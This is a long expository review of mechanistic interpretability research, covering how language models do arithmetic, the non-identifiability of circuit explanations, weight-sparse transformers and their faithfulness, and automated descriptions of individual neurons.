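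- Range: the neuron responds when a number or the result lies between two limits, such as a result from 150 to 180.
- Remainder: one neuron in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.
- Digit pattern: another responds when the tens digit of the result is 6.
- Equal numbers: the neuron responds when both numbers are the same.
- Several results: the neuron promotes a few unrelated answers. This type applies only to division.

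Some of these neurons directly promote the answers that fit their rule. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and mostly pass information to later layers. No single rule identifies the answer to 226 − 68, but 158 fits many of the rules, so many neurons each raise its score slightly.

A program matched neurons to rules. For each neuron, it took the problems that activated the neuron most and accepted a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of them. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons fitted at least one rule. Broad rules are easier to match by chance. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron with random activity would score about 50% on "the first number is even", while a match with "the result ends in 64" is very unlikely to be luck.

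Ablation gave better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems its rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The researchers also chose which neurons to remove using only the problem and the rules it satisfies. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero, while removing random neurons lowered it much less.

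These experiments show that the neurons matter where the rules predict they should, but not how much of the answer the rules capture, because Nikankin and colleagues never replaced a neuron's activity with the value its rule predicts. The rules are also poor at predicting mistakes. In a comparison of 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average. The neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems, but the rules alone don't explain why.

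### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for successive numbers contain waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a steady drift in one direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a wave of period 100, partly because it was strong and partly because we count in tens. Their formula is

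vector for a ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a table of fitted weights. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. Here four circles share one line, so nine values describe each number.

To test the formula, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the fitted vector for the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real vector and 6.13 for principal component analysis, a standard statistical summary, with nine values. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than principal component analysis, so the vectors probably contain some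 structure that the helix doesn't capture.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotation, as in the "clock" algorithm for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert that into an answer. For 36 + 59, the positions around the four circles are:

| Steps in a full turn | 36 | 59 | 36 + 59 | What the position shows |
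|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | Its last two digits are 95 |

If the model scored each candidate answer by adding up four equal waves, 95 would score 4.00 and 94 only 1.12. But 85 and 105 would each score 3.81, because they differ from 95 only on the longest wave. And 195 would tie with 95, so the model also needs the straight line, or an even longer wave, to tell them apart.

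The near-ties match GPT-J's mistakes. About 74% of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10. Forgetting to carry doesn't seem to explain this, since answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore attribute the errors to the final step, from helix to answer. In the real model, that step is messier than four equal waves, since the neurons' outputs are periodic but don't follow simple curves.

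They also fitted waves in a, b and a + b to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. With all other neurons ablated, the fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. Some of that success may come from the flexibility of the formulas, which have 27 adjustable numbers per neuron and about 124,000 in all.

A larger gap is that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one. They suspect the layers use trigonometric identities but couldn't isolate them in the model. Nanda and colleagues had the same difficulty with a network that only adds. The helix for a + b explained less of the behaviour in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama3.1-8B probably uses modified or additional methods.

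### Two paths to 95

The third account comes from an attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph splits into parallel paths, including one that estimates the size of the answer and another that finds its last digit.

| Path | Features for the inputs | Features that combine them | Features for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36, a number near 60 | "Near 36 plus near 60" | The sum is near 92 |
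| Last digit | Ends in 6, ends in 9 | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. So the two results together give 95. Haiku never has to carry a 1, although it described doing so when the researchers asked how it got the answer.

This method works as long as the rough estimate is within 5 of the true sum. A larger error would make the answer 10 too high or too low. A model that uses the helix would typically make the same mistake, so GPT-J's mistakes fit both accounts.

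The features in the third column work like entries in a lookup table. The model needs them because it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step by adding up a score for each number, just as a network can't recognise athletes by adding up scores for their first names and surnames. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature that was active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

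Experiments on Haiku itself mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough estimate mostly intact. Haiku then output 98, which ends in 8 as if the last digits added were 9 and 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when adding 6 and 6 would have given 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

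The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text with no visible sum. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year. The year is the volume number plus 1959, which gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They don't know how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition.

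### Are the three accounts rivals?

The first two can describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron computes

ReLU[cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9]

where s is the sum. This is above zero only when s ends in 5, so Nikankin and colleagues would file the neuron under digit patterns. Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a wave of period 10 with a threshold. With a period of 100 and a peak at 95, the same formula picks out sums from 88 to 102, which is a range rule (though it would respond again near 195).

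So a rule can describe when a neuron is active, while the helix describes the information that neuron reads. Ameisen and colleagues similarly say that Haiku's features broadly agree with the bag of rules, and regard the work on the helix as complementary.

The two accounts still partly conflict. Haiku has features for sums that begin with a particular digit, such as those from 90 to 99. A few smooth waves can't reproduce a sharp boundary between 89 and 90, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this may be part of what the helix fails to capture. But their own method may divide the computation unnaturally, and they concede that some of the less important features could be artefacts.

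The studies also tested GPT-J on different problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and told the model to output only a number, and it got 80.5% of sums right. It got 23% right when Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and gave no instruction. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so the model may have used partly different methods in the two studies.

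The accounts differ most clearly on how the model combines the two numbers. A lookup table has separate entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. A smooth wave of period 10 that peaks at 6 is still at 81% of its height at 7, so neurons that combine such waves would respond to both pairs. Researchers could find the neurons in the combining layers that matter most for 6 + 9, remove them, and test every pair of last digits. Accuracy should fall mostly on 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 if the model uses a table, but also on 7 + 8 if it combines waves.

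None of the three studies reports this test. Its result could also show that both accounts are partly right, since a model could store numbers as waves and still combine them with a lookup table. The helix is well supported as a description of how the numbers are stored, and Haiku has lookup features for the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't explain.

### Explaining types instead of parts

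All three groups explained what a type of component does and how the contributions add up, rather than explaining thousands of components one by one. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into five types, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one formula to all of them, and the Anthropic researchers grouped features that play the same role.

This can explain behaviour that no small circuit produces. It also leads to testable predictions, such as which problems the model will do worse on if a whole type of neuron is removed. The explanation can hold even when individual neurons don't fit their type exactly, because each contributes so little. For example, a neuron for even numbers might be inactive for 226, but other neurons would usually make up for it.

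But each neuron's exceptions matter when the model gets a problem wrong. The neurons' contributions then don't add up to the right answer, and an explanation that ignores the exceptions can't account for the error. The types also depend on who chooses them, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for patterns people can recognise. Their program found no rule for the other 9% of the neurons, and they saw no clear pattern when they inspected some of these by hand.

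### When several explanations pass the same tests

If two teams can divide the same neurons into different types and both descriptions pass their tests, neither team can claim that its description is the only correct one. Researchers call this non-identifiability: the available data fit more than one explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an argument that non-identifiability also underlies other problems in the field, including false positives and explanations that fail in new settings.

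The argument comes from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, in which Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits in small XOR networks and several valid interpretations of each. They also tried proposing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network, and again found more than one valid answer.

A circuit's outputs alone reveal little about how it computes them, as XOR shows. Suppose two logic gates each read both inputs, and a third gate combines their results. Each gate can be any of 16 types, which gives 4,096 designs, and 168 of them compute XOR. Some of these differ only in the order of the first two gates, or have one gate that computes XOR by itself. Others use different methods. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

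In 2026, a blogger who writes as unruly abstractions tried to choose between circuits in networks of this kind. One network had two hidden layers of two neurons each, and therefore ten connections and 1,024 possible subsets of them. Several circuits gave the right answer to all four possible inputs, and the blogger put the two best through further tests:

- Adding noise to the inputs made both circuits drift away from the full network, without a clear winner.
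- Inputs far outside the normal range, such as 0 and 10, didn't separate them either.
- Setting neurons that a circuit shares with the full network to other normal values gave one circuit a small advantage.
- Setting neurons outside the circuits to normal values made little difference. Setting them to extreme values changed the network's output in ways that neither circuit predicted.

The blogger preferred the circuit with the small advantage but was not convinced it was the right one. A second network, trained on inputs without noise, gave contradictory results. One of its circuits performed better with noise and another with unusual inputs.

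These networks are an extreme case in one respect, because XOR has only four inputs. A proposed method for addition has to account for 10,000, which rules out many more candidates. But a language model also contains vastly more possible circuits, and rival explanations with similar scores turn up there too. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, their full helix scored only slightly better than its circles without the straight line, 7.21 against 6.83.

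Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could adopt stricter tests or accept that there may be several good explanations. The second option is reasonable if the aim is to predict or control a model. Someone who wants to know how GPT-J is likely to get a sum wrong can use the helix without proving that nothing else fits. But to be called the full explanation, one of these accounts would also have to explain the combining step and the model's mistakes, and pass a test that its competitors fail.

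## Training a model to be easier to explain

In all the cases so far, researchers tried to explain a finished network. When the explanation is too long, they can instead train a network that is easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), where they trained small language models in which almost every connection is missing. They report that these models have much smaller circuits, and they explain one circuit down to its individual weights.

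In an ordinary (dense) model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. Training can therefore spread a concept over many neurons without adding connections. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept uses up connections that the model needs for something else.

### Holding weights at zero

Gao and colleagues used a design close to GPT-2's, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which they call channels. They trained the models on Python code written by other language models. After every training step, a program kept the weights furthest from zero in each table and set the rest to zero. If a table contained only 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, and the program kept half, the result would be 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough.

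The model starts out dense, and the share of nonzero weights usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. One table stays dense and adjusts the score of every possible next token using only the current token. This table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders make only the activity sparse, which leaves the meaningless weights between features that Ameisen and colleagues found. Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI project, points out in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that holding weights at zero is a simple way to rule out such interference.

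### Cutting out a circuit

The team wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Each circuit component is much smaller than an attention head: a single neuron, a single number in a head's query, key or value, or a single residual channel at the point where a layer reads from or writes to it.

The search gives each component an on-off switch and uses gradient descent to find the settings that minimise

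task loss + λ × number of components switched on

where λ sets how much a small circuit is worth. Components that are off stay fixed at their average activity over the training text. This is a stricter test than the one for GPT-2's name circuit, where the averages came from very similar sentences. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right continuation.

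To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues pruned in the same way a dense model that was about equally good at predicting ordinary code, since a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply because it does less. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks. Removing only a task's circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

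Measuring a circuit's size by its connections somewhat favours sparse models, because the search removes whole components, not individual connections. If a dense model's circuit keeps ten neurons and the ten channels they read, all 100 connections between them count, whether or not the task needs them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, instead counted components in models trained on short stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

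### How the model closes a string

The simplest circuit closes strings in Python code. The model has to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark, double or single, that opened it. The opening mark and the bracket before it form one token, either (" or ('.

| Component | Job |
|---|---|
| Two residual channels | One marks double quotes, the other single quotes |
| Quote detector: a neuron in the first MLP layer and the channel it writes to | Positive for both kinds of opening quote |
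| Quote type classifier: a second neuron in that layer and its channel | Positive for (" and negative for (' |
| Key channel of head 82 in layer 10 | Reads the quote detector, so that the head can find the opening quote |
| Query channel of the same head | Has a constant positive value at the last token |
| Value channel of the same head | Reads the quote type classifier |
| Residual channel 83 | Receives the head's output and determines which closing quote the model predicts |

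In an invented example, the opening quote gets an attention score of 6 and 20 other tokens each get 0. The head gives the quote e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, of its attention. If the classifier's value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head writes about 0.95 or −0.95 to channel 83. A positive value favours a double quote, and a negative value favours a single one.

Gao and colleagues count 12 components and nine connections, counting a channel once where a layer writes to it and again where another layer reads it. These are enough to do the task almost perfectly when everything else is fixed at its average. This comes closer to a full explanation than anything researchers have found in GPT-2 or Haiku, because it covers what each part computes and how the parts combine. The circuit is also far smaller than GPT-2's name circuit, where every head has 64 channels (Leo Gao, *An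 Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

However, the explanation covers only this task. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Across ordinary code, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, but the researchers chose it as an especially clear example. The query is also only approximately constant. Fixing it at one value across all the training text does about 18% as much damage as removing it.

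### Two circuits with looser explanations

Gao and colleagues worked out only three of the 20 circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose those three because they looked simple.

The second circuit determines whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the circuit could misclassify a long nested list as flat. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, the average after ten tokens is 0.1 in a flat list and 0.2 in a nested one. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is 0.05, lower than the flat list's was after ten.

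The researchers predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even without pruning. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting a stray open bracket in a comment. These are good tests because they use the whole model on inputs that were not used in the search. To get a simple account, though, the researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that they considered redundant, and rescaled some of the remaining components to compensate. The omitted parts have 1,217 connections, compared with 283 for the six channels they describe.

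The third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string, which determines how the code should add to it. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its initial value. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type. The researchers believe the circuit works this way, but they consider it only partly interpretable. They expect this circuit and the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

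### What it costs

If the total number of weights is fixed, keeping fewer of them nonzero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because training has more places to put those weights. But Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

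Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software could narrow the gap, but the team thinks sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency.

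Training a model with sparse activity takes less compute than training one with sparse weights. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters in which only a few features from a large fixed dictionary can pass into each MLP layer. They estimate that the larger model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar ability. The features are part of the model's own computation, so researchers don't need to approximate it with a separate autoencoder. But the weights that connect the features are still dense, so the method doesn't guarantee small circuits.

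### Does the circuit do what the model does?

A circuit that can do a task isn't necessarily the one the model uses. Drori showed this by pruning for a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 components got over 95% of these right, while choosing between "he" and "she" took about ten components. Pruning can therefore produce a circuit for a task the model never learned, although it needs more components to do so.

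Even on sensible tasks, the pruned circuits sometimes worked differently from the full model. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit. This still worked because the head's remaining value channels responded almost only to names. Another component responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

The clearest failure came on prompts outside the set used for pruning. Drori used openings such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Every prompt in the set had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the first name's gender or by using the opposite of the second's. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have relied on the second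 rule. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong on these same-gender prompts.

Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training itself. Unlike OpenAI's work, the replication also set removed components to zero, which usually gave much smaller circuits. Drori suspects that using averages instead of zeros would have made the circuits more faithful but added about 100 components for the "he" or "she" task.

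These results cast doubt on the sixteenfold reduction, which comes entirely from pruned circuits, but they don't refute the explanation of the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted how the unpruned model would fail. A stricter search might find larger circuits in both kinds of model, and nobody knows whether the sixteenfold ratio would stay the same. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early tests, replacing supposedly irrelevant activity with activity from random text hurt the circuits' performance much more than replacing it with averages.

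A circuit can also fail because the model can do the task without it. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained their own sparse version of GPT-2 small. On two of four tasks, including the name task, removing the circuit they found barely hurt the model's performance or even improved it. The model presumably had other ways to do these tasks. However, about a third of this model's weights were nonzero, far more than in OpenAI's sparsest models.

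In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time from a model, recorded where in ordinary text its predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. One weight in OpenAI's model, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". A rule passed if the places it covered accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text.

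About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. So sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret. But about 85% of the nonzero weights sampled in the sparse model still have no such rule, and a rule only describes when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### Bridges to a dense model

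Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with a bridge before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

Training rewards accurate translation. It also uses mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other:

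dense layers up to a bridge → encoder → remaining sparse layers → prediction

sparse layers up to a bridge → decoder → remaining dense layers → prediction

Both predictions should match the dense model's. Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense layers would match them too, but a four-layer model has 256 such mixtures, counting attention and MLP layers separately. The researchers therefore trained only on mixtures that switch once between sparse and dense layers.

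They tested the bridges on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. For the quotation task, they picked a channel in the sparse model that classifies the type of quote, and measured how its activity differed between single and double quotes. They sent this difference across the bridge and added the result to the dense model's activity on a double-quoted string. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the other task, a similar change made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

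This shows that the two hand-picked channels correspond to something that affects the dense model's output, but the dense model may still calculate the type of quote differently or use a different circuit afterwards. Researchers can often find a direction that changes a model's output by subtracting its activity on one kind of prompt from its activity on another. A bridge would have to carry over a whole circuit to be more useful than this subtraction. Gao and colleagues call their results preliminary.

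### Do the results apply to ordinary models?

OpenAI built these models to be readable, and nobody uses them for anything else. We can't assume that GPT-2, let alone a commercial model, closes a string the way one of them does. Sparse training may even force a network to learn methods that a dense one never would.

The team accepts part of this objection. It doesn't expect to use the method to train leading models or to fully explain existing ones, and Leo Gao calls having to train a new model a downside. The team's main goal, according to its announcement of the paper, is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. If sparse and dense models share the same basic mechanisms, researchers would learn from such a model what to look for in larger ones.

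There is some evidence that sparse and dense models use similar mechanisms. They agree on which tokens are hard to predict about as much as two dense models trained from different starting points do. The sparse circuit also revealed that long nested lists fool the sparse model, and the same lists fooled dense models of similar ability whose circuits nobody had analysed. But this is only one example, and models can share a weakness without sharing a mechanism.

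Direct comparisons of circuits are hard to interpret. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a 416-million-parameter transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The two versions' circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. They seemed to share many attention heads, but this depended on how the researchers broke ties between heads with equal scores. Low overlap doesn't rule out a shared method, since two models could run the same algorithm in different heads. For now, the team's reply is a plausible hypothesis with little evidence from inside dense models.

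Other researchers start from an existing model and make it sparser. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo with a penalty on attention links between tokens. OLMo kept only 0.44% of its attention links, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The resulting circuits had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The small rise in loss shows that the model can work without the other links, but the original may still have used them.

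Yan and colleagues replaced each of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP weight tables with the product of two sparse ones. After some further training, the new model predicted text about as well as their sparse model trained from scratch, and needed less than 1% as much training text. Because this training rewarded good predictions rather than similarity to GPT-2 small, the new model may compute its predictions differently from the original. Sparser weights also don't always make a model's computation simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

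Researchers can also use readable models to test the tools they apply to ordinary ones, even if the two kinds of model don't resemble each other. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small story-writing model in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time. Most of the model's neurons are easy to describe, so they could check whether other methods recover those neurons.

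They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, setting both to the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They compared what each neuron writes to the residual stream with the closest learned feature. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with only 1% error, so even a very accurate substitute for a layer can have features that differ noticeably from the layer's neurons.

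## Describing every neuron automatically

OpenAI made its sparse models readable by using far more computing power to train them than ordinary models need. Researchers can instead leave a model unchanged and spend the computing power on interpreting it. In automated interpretability, language models write descriptions of a network's components and test them. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, which is too many for a team of people to study carefully but not for a program. Automation would make a full explanation possible if the number of components were the only obstacle.

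### Explain, simulate, score

An OpenAI project from 2023, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, set the pattern for this work:

1. A language model, the explainer, reads passages in which the neuron's activity is marked on each token, and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. Another model, the simulator, sees only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activity on each token.
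3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activity.

A common score is the correlation between a neuron's actual activity and the activity a simulator predicts from the description, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a useless description. In an invented example, a neuron's activity is 8 on "pitcher", 6 on "External" and 0 on four other tokens. A simulator told that the neuron responds to baseball predicts 10 on "pitcher" and 0 everywhere else. The correlation is 0.76, even though the description misses the neuron's response to "External".

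Few neurons scored well. Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at Goodfire, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the same year as the project, a human rater at Anthropic scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. Olah and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders.

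But a low score doesn't show which step failed. The neuron may have no short description, the explainer may have missed a good one, or the simulator may have misapplied a good one. A single description also works poorly for a neuron that responds to several things. *NeuronScope* (2026) therefore uses several agents (language models that plan and carry out a series of steps) to group a neuron's responses by meaning. The agents describe each group and revise the descriptions by comparing them with the neuron's activity.

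### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Interest in neurons revived partly because neuron circuits turned out to be much smaller than expected. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They ranked the model's neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between "are" and "is", kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values.

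Two changes to the usual method made the circuits smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, where every number mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Using each neuron's activity before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second change was to use RelP, a better way to estimate each neuron's effect, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in this comparison.

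With both changes, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons reproduced its preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated the preference. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller, and features also leave errors that nobody can interpret.

The figure of 200 covers only the choice between two forms of a verb. Neurons that make verbs in general more likely raise the scores of both forms equally, so the figure excludes them. The attention heads also kept running, and RelP holds their attention patterns fixed, so these circuits don't explain where the model attends.

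Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the chat version of the Llama model. Their program selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 neurons formed six groups that matched Anthropic's. Strengthening or weakening any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model name other states' capitals. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

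This is good evidence that some neurons have clear roles, but the diagram leaves out 234 of the 257. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Do most neurons have one job?

Cammarata makes a broader claim, about all of a model's neurons. It concerns neuron poles, which exist because neurons in many newer models multiply two readings of the residual stream:

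activity = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the residual stream, g and u are the neuron's two sets of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If g·x is 4 and u·x is −2, the activity is about −7.9, and the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. A neuron can therefore be strongly active at either a positive or a negative pole, and the two poles may have different effects.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates come from preliminary audits. The share of whole neurons with one main job would be lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have a different job at each.

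The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop might count two or three unrelated jobs rather than one. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the neurons that still seem polysemantic.

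Weak activations complicate the count further. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. It also often responds when the next word is "boat". Cammarata's tool listed these cases as unrelated jobs because it used only the preceding text.

Cammarata acknowledges these problems and doesn't think a single score matters much. The more important claim is that a neuron's functions are related rather than arbitrary. If so, a description can state what they have in common instead of listing them all.

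The change from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress, because the two figures come from different models, tools and tests. The 2023 project tested whether a description could predict a neuron's activity, while Cammarata counted a neuron's jobs. A neuron could have a single job that nobody can describe precisely enough to predict when the neuron will be active.

Cammarata also disputes the older evidence for superposition, much of which came from the image model InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In a model with the same size and training data but later improvements in architecture, 99–100% were. This suggests that a shortage of neurons wasn't what made the original ones hard to interpret. The result is weaker evidence about language models, which have a different architecture and task.

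### Goodfire's tests

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more measurements. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons between them. For every token, the researchers first kept the activations of the 320 most active neurons and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

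Few neurons matter much at any one token, but the set of 320 changes from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that researchers can ignore the other 92.2%.

A 2.9% rise in loss does little harm on a typical token. If the loss were 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that small changes in loss can be misleading. Inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model typically made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq also noted that a method could miss most of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. A model could therefore lose a skill that few texts require with little change in its average loss on ordinary text.

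Next, Tigges and colleagues sorted each neuron's activations by what they do in the model. They traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons used it, and put activations with similar traces into the same mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the others. One neuron, for instance, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

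This is more informative than grouping texts by topic, because texts that look unrelated may activate a neuron for the same reason. But the study's results are strongest for a neuron's highest and lowest 3% of activations, where the neuron has most of its influence. A rare mode is also easy to miss. If a mode accounts for 1 in 10,000 of a neuron's strong activations, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it.

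Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the inactive passages were random text. Random text makes the test fairly easy, since the description "places in Texas" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Dallas. The same accuracy would also be much less useful in a search for rare cases. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of both active and inactive passages. For every 1,000 passages, the judge would flag about 51, and about 50 of those would be false alarms.

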